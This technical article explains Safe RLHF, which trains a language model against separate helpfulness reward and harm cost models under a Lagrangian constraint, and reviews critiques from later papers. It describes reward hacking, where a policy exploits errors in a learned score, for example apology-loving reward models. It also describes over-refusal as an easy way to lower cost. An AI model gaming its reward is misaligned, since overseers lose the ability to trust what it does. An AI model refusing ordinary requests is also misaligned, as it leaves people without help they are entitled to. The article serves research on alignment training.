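# Separate helpfulness rewards and harmlessness costs in constrained RLHF

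## Why score helpfulness and harmlessness separately?

Safe RLHF trains a language model to give helpful answers while keeping the average harm in those answers below a set limit. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard technique for turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ordinary RLHF usually reduces those comparisons to a single score, while Safe RLHF uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is.

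In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) motivate the split with two answers to a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. Answer A is a refusal, with the explanation that the assistant gives no advice on illegal activities. Answer B provides the requested advice, beginning with careful planning and patience. B ranks higher on helpfulness because it does what the user asked and is better structured, while A ranks higher on harmlessness. An annotator who can give only one overall ranking will presumably put A first, as in the paper's diagram of conventional RLHF, but that ranking doesn't record that B was more helpful.

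The loss hardly matters for a question this extreme. It matters more for a question about medication, for example, where one answer is vague and safe and the other is detailed and slightly risky. Each annotator then has to decide alone how much risk to accept for a more useful answer, and nothing ensures that different annotators weigh the two the same way. The rankings used to train the model record only which answer each annotator preferred.

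### RLHF in outline

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt x, and an annotator marks the better one (y_w) and the worse one (y_l). Thousands of these comparisons are used to train a reward model r(x, y), typically a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

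$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

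The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of zero has no special meaning. This doesn't matter when the aim is to make the reward as high as possible. But a limit needs a fixed point on the scale, so the cost model in Safe RLHF also learns from labels that mark individual answers as safe or harmful.

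Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model in training, now called the policy π, writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the choices behind better-than-expected answers more likely, and it clips each update so that no single step changes the policy much. On top of this comes a charge for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The full objective is

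$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy and the reference model behave identically, and it grows as the policy more often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. Dai and colleagues apply the reward only at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) but apply the KL penalty at every token.

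How much the charge does in practice varies. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the term altogether. (The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the reward scales differ.)

### Exploiting a learned score

A reward model learns from a finite set of annotators' choices to predict what they would prefer, and it makes mistakes. Exploitation, also called overoptimization or reward hacking, means raising a learned score while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

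A policy can come to exploit the reward model's errors simply because training selects for high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model errs in its favour, and training reinforces it in either case. Training also moves the policy away from the answers that the annotators compared. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. A reward model that was accurate on the original answers may still misjudge answers in those regions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the problem to the policy learning from samples of its own changing output in RLHF, which does not happen in supervised training.

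*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature and scores the rare third answer highest. On the model's ordinary output, the reward seems accurate because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. But the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). As β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the third answer, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 towards 0.4.

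*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, a pattern the policy could easily exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated reward model overoptimization as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so they could measure the true score as well as the learned one. The true score first rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declines, according to the summary of their result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026).

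Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed in training. Because of the logarithm, collecting more labels is a slow way to reduce exploitation. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises log M by half, so the KL divergence that the data can support also grows by about half. The formula closely fits their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though a gold model's judgments are more consistent than those of a large group of people.

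All of this also applies to a cost model, with the sign reversed. Training pushes the cost down, so the dangerous errors are harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe. Splitting one score into two replaces one imperfect target with two, and experiments are needed to tell whether that is an improvement.

### Weighting a goal or limiting it

A developer with a helpfulness score r and a harm score c can combine them and train on r − νc, where ν is a constant. Dai and colleagues call this reward shaping and use it as the fixed-weight baseline in their experiments. With ν = 2, a response with one extra point of harm scores higher only if it also has more than two extra points of helpfulness. The developer chooses ν before training but learns how harmful the finished model is only afterward. If it is too harmful, the developer has to choose another ν and train again.

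With a limit, the developer instead states the highest average cost that is acceptable, and training finds the exchange rate. It is the difference between a pollution tax and a pollution cap. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity open, while a cap fixes the quantity and lets the price adjust. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the same vocabulary when they call the adjusting weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, a "shadow price for harmfulness". In symbols, the constrained problem is

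$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

Both expectations average over the training prompts and the policy's own answers. The cost c is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The developer chooses the threshold τ, and a lower τ is stricter.

The constrained and weighted approaches are closely related. Chittepu and colleagues show that, if scores are bounded and some policy gets strictly below the limit, solving the constrained problem is equivalent to solving the weighted one at the right λ. A developer who guessed that λ in advance and used it as ν would get the same policy. With a constraint, the developer doesn't have to guess this value, which is likely to change whenever the prompts, scorers or starting model change. A developer can also combine the two approaches.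 *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) puts fixed weights on some objectives and adjustable multipliers on those that have a limit.

A limit also changes what happens once the model is safe enough. Under a fixed weight, training keeps rewarding every further drop in cost, and the easiest way to get one may be to refuse more requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on replacing human harmlessness labels with AI feedback, observes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Under a limit, training can focus more on helpfulness once the cost is below the limit, but nothing then rewards the model for being safer than the limit requires.

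Dai and colleagues first required the cost c ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the expected cost instead. This made the problem tractable but also allowed very safe answers to offset harmful ones.

The formal framework for this separation, the constrained Markov decision process, is older than language models. It describes an agent that acts step by step, collects a reward and one or more separate costs, and may use only policies whose expected total costs stay under given thresholds. The framework comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must respect such limits while pursuing a goal.

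### From one assistant with two goals to two scorers

The conflict was familiar by April 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in their paper on a helpful and harmless assistant that the two qualities "often stand in opposition to each other". Some of their early policies were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers already collected separate data for each quality. Crowdworkers produced the helpfulness data by asking the model for assistance and picking the better answer. They produced the harmlessness data by trying to provoke the model, a practice called red-teaming, and picking the more harmful answer. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

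But each pair of answers was labeled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, not both, and the main assistant learned from one preference model trained on the mixture, so a single score combined the two qualities. Dai and colleagues note that other groups had trained separate reward models for different qualities, but someone then had to set the weights between them by hand.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset released in July 2023 by a group at Peking University, rates the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The group took red-teaming prompts, many of them from Anthropic's data, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer them. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it was free of risk in all of them. Then they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and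 once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The dataset has safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons on each criterion, and as far as its creators knew, it was the first to separate the two.

*BeaverTails* also contains an early test of separate scoring. GPT-4 compared fine-tuned models with the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained with separate reward and cost scores won 85.57% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. A model trained on a single mixed ranking won 65.07% on helpfulness and 68.64% on harmlessness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate labels, because only the first model was trained with an adaptive multiplier.

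Dai and colleagues say that separate questions make the annotators' job easier. In their data, annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Annotators for *BeaverTails* also ranked the two qualities separately, but they agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the level Dai and colleagues found for overall preference. The prompts and conditions differed, so the *BeaverTails* figures don't refute the earlier result, but the gain in agreement looks fragile. Agreement in *BeaverTails* was much higher, at 81.68%, when annotators judged simply whether an answer was safe.

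*Safe RLHF* followed in October 2023, from the same university and many of the same authors. Dai and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 and describe it as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

Researchers still use this formulation and keep changing what the limits apply to. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, treats actionable help with harmful requests and refusal of benign ones as separate costs, each with its own limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy tried during training to respect the limits, not just the final one.

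This set-up leaves several questions open. How does a model trained on comparisons learn a zero point that separates safe answers from harmful ones? What makes λ change, and does it settle? How much better than a fixed weight did the method do in the original experiments, and what should τ be when cost has no natural unit? Is a stricter kind of limit feasible, given that an acceptable average can hide a lot of harm? Can developers avoid reinforcement learning, or the two scorers themselves? Can they set a limit for each kind of harm, or enforce one only while the model writes? Are two learned scores really harder to game than one?

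## How are the reward model and the cost model trained?

The reward model learns from rankings of helpfulness. The cost model learns from rankings of harmlessness and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The rankings show which of two answers is more harmful, and the labels show the threshold between safe and unsafe. Researchers disagree about whether a cost model needs both, and one group has since dropped the rankings while another has dropped the labels.

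### What the annotators do

Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote three to six answers to every prompt. k answers give k(k−1)/2 pairs to compare, so six answers give 15. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

Annotators start with the safety label, which covers 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They judge the question and answer as a pair. Under Ji and colleagues' guidelines for *BeaverTails*, a pair with a harmful question can be safe if the answer removes the risk, but an answer that simply agrees with a bigoted remark is unsafe. False statements count as unsafe only if they concern safety, law or morality. An inaccurate account of what happened on 6 January is therefore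 labelled safe, while telling a user that it is fine to eat 4,000 mg of salt is labelled unsafe.

In the second stage, annotators see these labels and rank the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The top answer for harmlessness is the one that best removes the risk in the question, so a refusal that adds advice or legal facts ranks above a bare refusal. When ranking for helpfulness, annotators ignore safety, morality and even correctness, and judge only whether the answer gives the user what they wanted.

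The harmlessness ranking must agree with the safety labels, so every unsafe answer ranks below every safe one. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it, and the research team then corrects the affected comparisons.

Ji and colleagues adopted the two-stage design after their first attempt failed. For the first two weeks, annotators labelled and ranked in a single pass. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what makes a reply to a harmful question harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the harmlessness judgement into 14 categories raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

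Dai and colleagues also screened their annotators. They kept 70 of about 200 candidates, all of whom matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time, and they accepted a batch of work only if a sample of it met the same standard. This makes the labels consistent, but it also ties them to one team's definition of harm.

### The two losses

Dai and colleagues train the reward model and the cost model separately, starting each from LLaMA-7B, an open language model the same size as the policy. The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the helpfulness comparisons.

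If a cost model were trained in the same way, with "more harmful" in place of "more helpful", it would rank answers well, but its zero would be as arbitrary as the reward model's. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so training could shift the scores for each prompt by a different constant. The model could give a harmless cake recipe +4 and bomb instructions −2 and still rank the answers to each prompt correctly. Safe RLHF constrains the average cost over many prompts, and an average of such scores would mean very little.

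The safety labels remove this freedom. Let y_h be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_m the milder one, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_m)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_m\, c(x,y_m)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ranking loss. The other two are standard classification losses, which are small when unsafe answers score well above zero and safe answers well below it.

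Dai and colleagues show that the added terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model. They imagine an answer y_0 on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. Under the model, an unsafe answer y is more harmful than y_0 with probability σ(c(x,y) − 0) = σ(c(x,y)), and a safe answer is less harmful than y_0 with probability σ(0 − c(x,y)) = σ(−c(x,y)). Both cases can be written as σ(s·c(x,y)), the form used in the loss, where s is +1 for unsafe answers and −1 for safe ones. Each label therefore works as one more comparison, made with y_0. Nobody has to write y_0, since only its cost enters the formula. Because the same zero applies to every prompt, it also fixes the constant that the rankings leave free for each prompt.

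For example, suppose a user asks how to get into a locked house. One answer explains how to defeat the lock, and annotators label it unsafe. The other suggests calling a locksmith, and they label it safe. The table shows the loss for two possible cost models. The second model gives both answers three points more than the first model does.

| Cost of unsafe answer | Cost of safe answer | Ranking term | Label term, unsafe answer | Label term, safe answer | Total loss |
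|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.474 | 0.802 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.127 | 0.011 | 2.579 | 2.717 |

The gap between the answers is two points in both rows, so the ranking term is the same. But in the second row the locksmith answer has a positive cost, and its label term rises from 0.474 to 2.579. Training would mainly lower that score.

Dai and colleagues also add a small penalty on the square of each score to both losses to make training more stable. Its weight was zero in the first round and 0.01 afterwards. On its own, this penalty would also fix the free constants, but at the wrong values. It would centre the scores for each prompt around zero, so even if all the answers to a prompt were safe, some would score above zero and count as unsafe.

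According to Dai and colleagues, the rankings give the direction in which to improve the policy during training, and the predicted labels make it possible to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Without a meaningful zero, the cost cannot be compared with the limit, and the method falls back to a fixed weight on cost.

### How accurate are the scorers?

Dai and colleagues tested each pair of reward and cost models on comparisons held out from training. They also trained a "unified" pair on balanced data from all three rounds, which they used to evaluate the finished language models, not to train them.

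| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: correct rankings | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: correct rankings | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: correct safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The reward model and the cost model each rank about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is respectable given that annotators often disagree about these rankings, but each model still gets about one pair in four wrong.

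The cost model is more accurate on labels, though its accuracy drops by 11 points after the first round, probably because the answers became harder to judge. First-round answers came from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers about half the time. Later answers came from models that had already been trained for safety, and the harmful ones often mixed safe and harmful content. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, one such model refused but then discussed the merits of knives and guns. At about 85% accuracy, roughly one answer in seven gets a cost with the wrong sign.

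The reward model's scores carry little information about safety. Ji and colleagues compared them with the safety labels on test data and found no significant correlation, while the cost scores of safe and unsafe answers separated clearly. The annotation was designed to produce this result, since annotators are told to ignore harm when they rank helpfulness. It also means that the reward model does not guard against the cost model's mistakes. However, the comparison used existing answers, and the two scores may be related differently in answers from a policy trained on both.

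### Is a plain classifier a better cost model?

Dai and colleagues tried a simpler design that relies on the labels for the zero point and drops the rankings. They used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did.

In a similar experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either the mean or the highest of the 14 probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the original Alpaca-7B. The policy trained with the highest probability won 64.50% of comparisons on harmlessness and 74.00% on helpfulness, while the one trained with the mean won 59.07% and 69.43%. The policy trained with the ranking-based cost model had won more than 82% on both.

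Ji and colleagues suggest that the mean did worst because the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is. An answer flagged in one category can be worse than an answer flagged in three. A classifier may also give a weak training signal, because its loss doesn't train it to distinguish a bad answer from a terrible one. The comparison is fair only if the classifier runs had a suitable limit of their own. The limit of zero that suits the cost model would be impossible to meet with these classifiers, because a probability is never negative.

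Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that training on rankings can make the cost model give a safe answer a positive cost. When annotators compare two safe answers, they still have to rank one as more harmful, and the ranking loss pushes its cost up. Its safety label pushes the cost down, but k answers give k(k−1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. With enough answers, they argue, the comparisons outweigh the labels.

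Their example needs only five answers. One safe answer has its cost fixed at −0.9. Another, also safe, is slightly more harmful, and its cost c is free to move. With N comparisons between the two kinds of answer and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on c is

$$L(c) = -N \log \sigma(c + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-c).$$

Raising c shrinks the first term and increases the second. The two pressures balance when

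$$\sigma(c) = \frac{N}{K}\,\big(1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)\big).$$

At c = 0.1, the left side is 0.525 and the bracket on the right is 0.269, so the two sides balance when N/K is about 2. Five answers give ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of exactly 2, so the safe answer gets a cost of about 0.1, just inside the unsafe region. The ratio equals (K−1)/2, so it grows as more answers are added.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on two assumptions that don't hold in Safe RLHF. The first is that each label counts once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, both labels appear again with every comparison, so labels never become scarce. N/K is then 1 however many answers there are, and the balance falls at c = −0.45, which is safe. (The formula in *BeaverTails* averages the labels over single answers instead. That halves their weight and brings the result back to about 0.1, but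 even then the number of answers makes no difference.)

The second assumption is that the safer answer's score stays at −0.9. In real training that score moves too, and lowering it satisfies both the answer's own label and the ranking. If both scores can move, nothing in the loss favors putting either above zero. For a single pair of safe answers, the loss of Dai and colleagues, with their later penalty of 0.01 on squared scores, is lowest at costs of about −5.4 and −2.5. The annotation rule also helps by requiring unsafe answers to rank below safe ones. An annotator's rankings and labels therefore can't contradict each other, and a sufficiently flexible cost model can satisfy them all.

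So Pandit and colleagues have found a real tension, but not the structural flaw they describe. The tension could still cause errors in practice, because a real cost model has limited capacity and learns from noisy data. A second calculation in their paper doesn't support their argument. It reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model has scored correctly, with the safe answer at −0.92 and the unsafe one at 2.61, but it puts the safe answer in the position the formula reserves for the more harmful one. With the answers in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44.

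### Testing the two designs

Pandit and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, using their own cost model. It is a single classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, that outputs the probability that an answer is unsafe. They started with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which had already had safety training, and retrained its top six layers on 2,500 question-answer pairs. Many of these pairs involve jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Others have harmless answers that contain alarming words.

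They claim that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to such words more than to meaning. In three of their examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.72 to advice on crushing the competition at a bake sale, 0.59 to tips for killing time at an airport, and 0.985 to a polite refusal to suggest a good place for a murder. Their own classifier scored the three at 0.42, 0.02 and 0.08.

They found the same pattern on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human judges approved the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 221 of the harmless prompts and its refusals of 179 of the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF cost model approved the policy's answers to 18 of the harmless prompts and its refusals of 14 of the harmful ones.

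By these numbers, the cost model flags almost everything, and keywords may be only part of the reason. If every score were too high, harmless answers and refusals would be flagged too. Running the cost model on ordinary answers with no alarming words would help test this, but Pandit and colleagues report only their own classifier's scores for those. The order of the examples is better evidence for their claim about keywords. A refusal to help with a murder scores much worse than tips for an airport, which a uniform shift in scores would not explain.

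Pandit and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the original paper. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, they report that the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. This gives an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. The gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of examples. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version of the cost model, or the boundary between safe and unsafe answers may have been misplaced when the scores were converted. The original scores can be any positive or negative number, with the boundary at 0, so someone must have rescaled them to get values between 0 and 1. On the usual logistic scale, the boundary moves to 0.5.

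The most relevant experiment is the one in which Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each cost model. They kept the Lagrangian training of Safe RLHF and replaced only the cost model. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the share of answers that human judges called safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the share that was both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. An independent safety classifier, WildGuard, found a similar gain, from 53% to 68%. (Their full method also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and it reached 91.5% safe.)

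Ji and colleagues tested something different, which may explain why their result looks like the opposite of this one. They used 14 category classifiers and asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better. Pandit and colleagues used one classifier and asked people whether each answer was safe, on jailbreak prompts much like those in the classifier's training data. Pandit and colleagues also changed the loss, the training data and the starting model all at once, so any of the three could account for the improvement. The data is a strong candidate because the original cost model was trained on few prompts of this kind.

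They come closer to a controlled test when they train their classifier on the Safe RLHF data, where it labels 97.0% of the 1,000 test examples correctly. But the starting model is still different, and accuracy on labels doesn't show how well a policy would learn from the scores. A controlled test would train the same starting model on the same data with and without the rankings, then train a policy using each model's scores. For now, the evidence favours the rankings over a set of category classifiers, and better jailbreak data over the original data, but it does little to show whether rankings help when everything else is equal.

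### Dropping the labels instead

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the opposite change and train the cost model with only the ranking loss, which is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They say that the label terms "artificially inflate" the cost of harmful answers and deflate the cost of harmless ones. Their method also adds a statistical test that a policy must pass before release.

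The label terms push scores away from zero, but they also make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Without them, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. These constants won't be random in a trained network, since similar prompts tend to get similar scores, but nothing in the loss puts the boundary of harm at zero. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless treat answers with a cost above zero as harmful when they plot their results, and their statistical guarantee applies to the average of these same scores. Their experiments can't show how much dropping the label terms matters, because their method and the Safe RLHF baseline used the same cost model.

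## How does the Lagrangian method balance reward against cost during training?

Safe RLHF finishes training the reward and cost models before it trains the policy, so the main unknown left is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost. If λ is too low, the average cost stays above the limit, and if it is too high, the policy loses helpfulness by reducing cost further than the limit requires. The Lagrangian method starts with a guess for λ and adjusts it during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below.

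### Turning the limit into a price

Write F(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) for the quantity that training should maximise. The Lagrangian subtracts the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by λ:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = F(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big).$$

The constrained problem is then the same as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

If a policy's average cost is above τ, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily negative, so that policy can never be the maximum. If the average cost is at or below τ, the minimum over λ is F, which λ = 0 always gives. Dai and colleagues write the same problem with the signs flipped, minimizing over the policy and maximizing over λ, and they approach it by updating the policy and λ in turn.

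For a fixed λ, the policy maximises E[r − λc] minus the KL penalty, just as in fixed-weight training with ν = λ, so λ sets how heavily harm is penalised. The right value, λ\*, also measures how strongly the limit restricts helpfulness, since loosening τ by a small amount δ raises the best achievable F by about λ\*δ. If the best policy is already below the limit, λ\* is zero.

For example, suppose a model can either refuse a risky question, with reward 0 and cost −1, or answer it in full, with reward 1 and cost 1. If the limit on average cost is 0 and we ignore the KL penalty, the best allowed policy answers half the time. With multiplier λ, each response scores its reward minus λ times its cost, so refusing scores λ and answering scores 1 − λ. The highest-scoring policy always answers when λ is below 0.5 and always refuses when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two scores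 the same, so maximizing the score doesn't select the half-and-half policy that meets the limit.

### One step of training

The algorithm, known in safe reinforcement learning as PPO-Lagrangian, combines PPO with an adjustable multiplier. Each step in Safe RLHF goes as follows.

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch, with somewhat more randomness than usual (a sampling temperature of 1.2).
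2. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished answer. The algorithm subtracts half of the KL penalty at each token from the reward and adds the other half to the cost.
3. For every token, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much higher the outcome was than expected at that point. It does this separately for reward and cost, so the same token can have a good reward advantage and a bad cost advantage.
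4. PPO turns the reward advantages into a loss L_R and the cost advantages into a loss L_C. The policy takes a gradient step that reduces (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ).
5. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost scores and uses it to change λ.

L_R falls as expected reward rises, and L_C falls as expected cost rises, so the minus sign in step 4 pushes cost down. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9, cost has 90% of the weight. Without the division, a higher λ would also make the updates larger.

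Dai and colleagues add a supervised loss on the Alpaca instruction data, with a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. They divide the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but not this loss, so its weight relative to reward grows as λ rises.

The printed formula for L_C applies PPO's clipping in the wrong direction. PPO computes two values, one with a cap on how far a token's probability has moved and one without, and takes the smaller. This is the cautious choice when the goal is to raise a quantity. The formula also takes the smaller value for cost, but the goal there is to lower the quantity, so the larger value would be the cautious choice. Read literally, the formula doesn't restrain big moves that lower cost, and it removes the correction for tokens that have moved far in the harmful direction. An implementation avoids this if it combines the reward and cost advantages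 first and clips the result once.

### How λ changes

With c̄ for the moving average of cost, the update is

$$\ln \lambda' = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - \tau).$$

Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive. The update has an extra factor of λ because, by the chain rule, the derivative of λ(c̄ − τ) with respect to ln λ is λ(c̄ − τ).

In the third round, Dai and colleagues started from λ = 1, with α = 0.04 and a cost limit of τ = −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.083. If the average cost is −5, ln λ falls by 0.08 and λ becomes about 0.923. In the first case, λ rises even though the average cost is on the safe side of the cost model's zero, because the limit is stricter than zero.

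The factor of λ in the update rule makes λ change quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. If the average cost stayed 2 points above the limit, λ would go from 1 to about 4 in ten updates and past 60 in fourteen. If the cost stayed 2 points below the limit, λ would need about twelve updates to halve and about 110 to reach 0.1. Getting from 0.1 back to 1 would again take more than a hundred updates with the cost 2 points too high. In real training the cost responds to λ, so λ won't follow these paths for long. But the formula puts no upper bound on λ, and after a long safe stretch λ responds slowly to new harm.

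### What splitting the KL penalty does

Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly because they divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. Let k be the log ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for a whole answer, whose average is the KL divergence. The adjusted scores are r − (β/2)k and c + (β/2)k. Substituting them into the mixture gives

$$\frac{\big(r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big) - \lambda\big(c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k.$$

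Relative to the mixture, the KL penalty always has weight β/2, whatever λ is. To compare it with the reward alone, multiply through by 1 + λ:

$$r - \lambda c - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\,k.$$

Measured on the reward's own scale, the weight therefore grows with λ. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at λ = 0, 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.3 at λ = 5. It equals the β in the constrained problem only at λ = 1.

If training settles at some λ\*, the policy solves a constrained problem whose KL weight is β(1 + λ\*)/2, a value the developer didn't choose. A stricter cost limit requires a higher λ, which also holds the policy closer to the reference model. This probably reduces helpfulness more than safety, because at a high λ the mixture gives most of its weight to cost and little to reward. It also complicates comparisons with fixed-weight training, since two runs with the same nominal β can have different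 effective KL weights.

### Delay and oscillation

λ carries the memory of past violations. It keeps rising for as long as the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just when the cost gets down to the limit, and by then it is usually higher than it needs to be. The cost keeps falling, λ drops, the policy drifts back towards riskier answers, and the cycle can start again. The moving average adds to the delay because it still includes answers from earlier versions of the policy.

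In the example with two answers, if there is no KL penalty, raising λ from just below 0.5 to just above it switches the policy from always answering to always refusing. The penalty makes the change gradual. If the reference model answers half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy answers 73% of the time at λ = 0.45, 50% at 0.5 and 27% at 0.55. A 10% error in λ therefore still changes the answer rate sharply, by 23 percentage points.

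Evidence of this problem comes from safe reinforcement learning in games. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the 3D shooter Doom, such as hitting moving targets with rockets without harming bystanders. They trained agents with six methods, running each five times for 500 million steps per run. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the cost limits but didn't meet them consistently, because changes in the multiplier caused fluctuations. It also often earned the lowest rewards.

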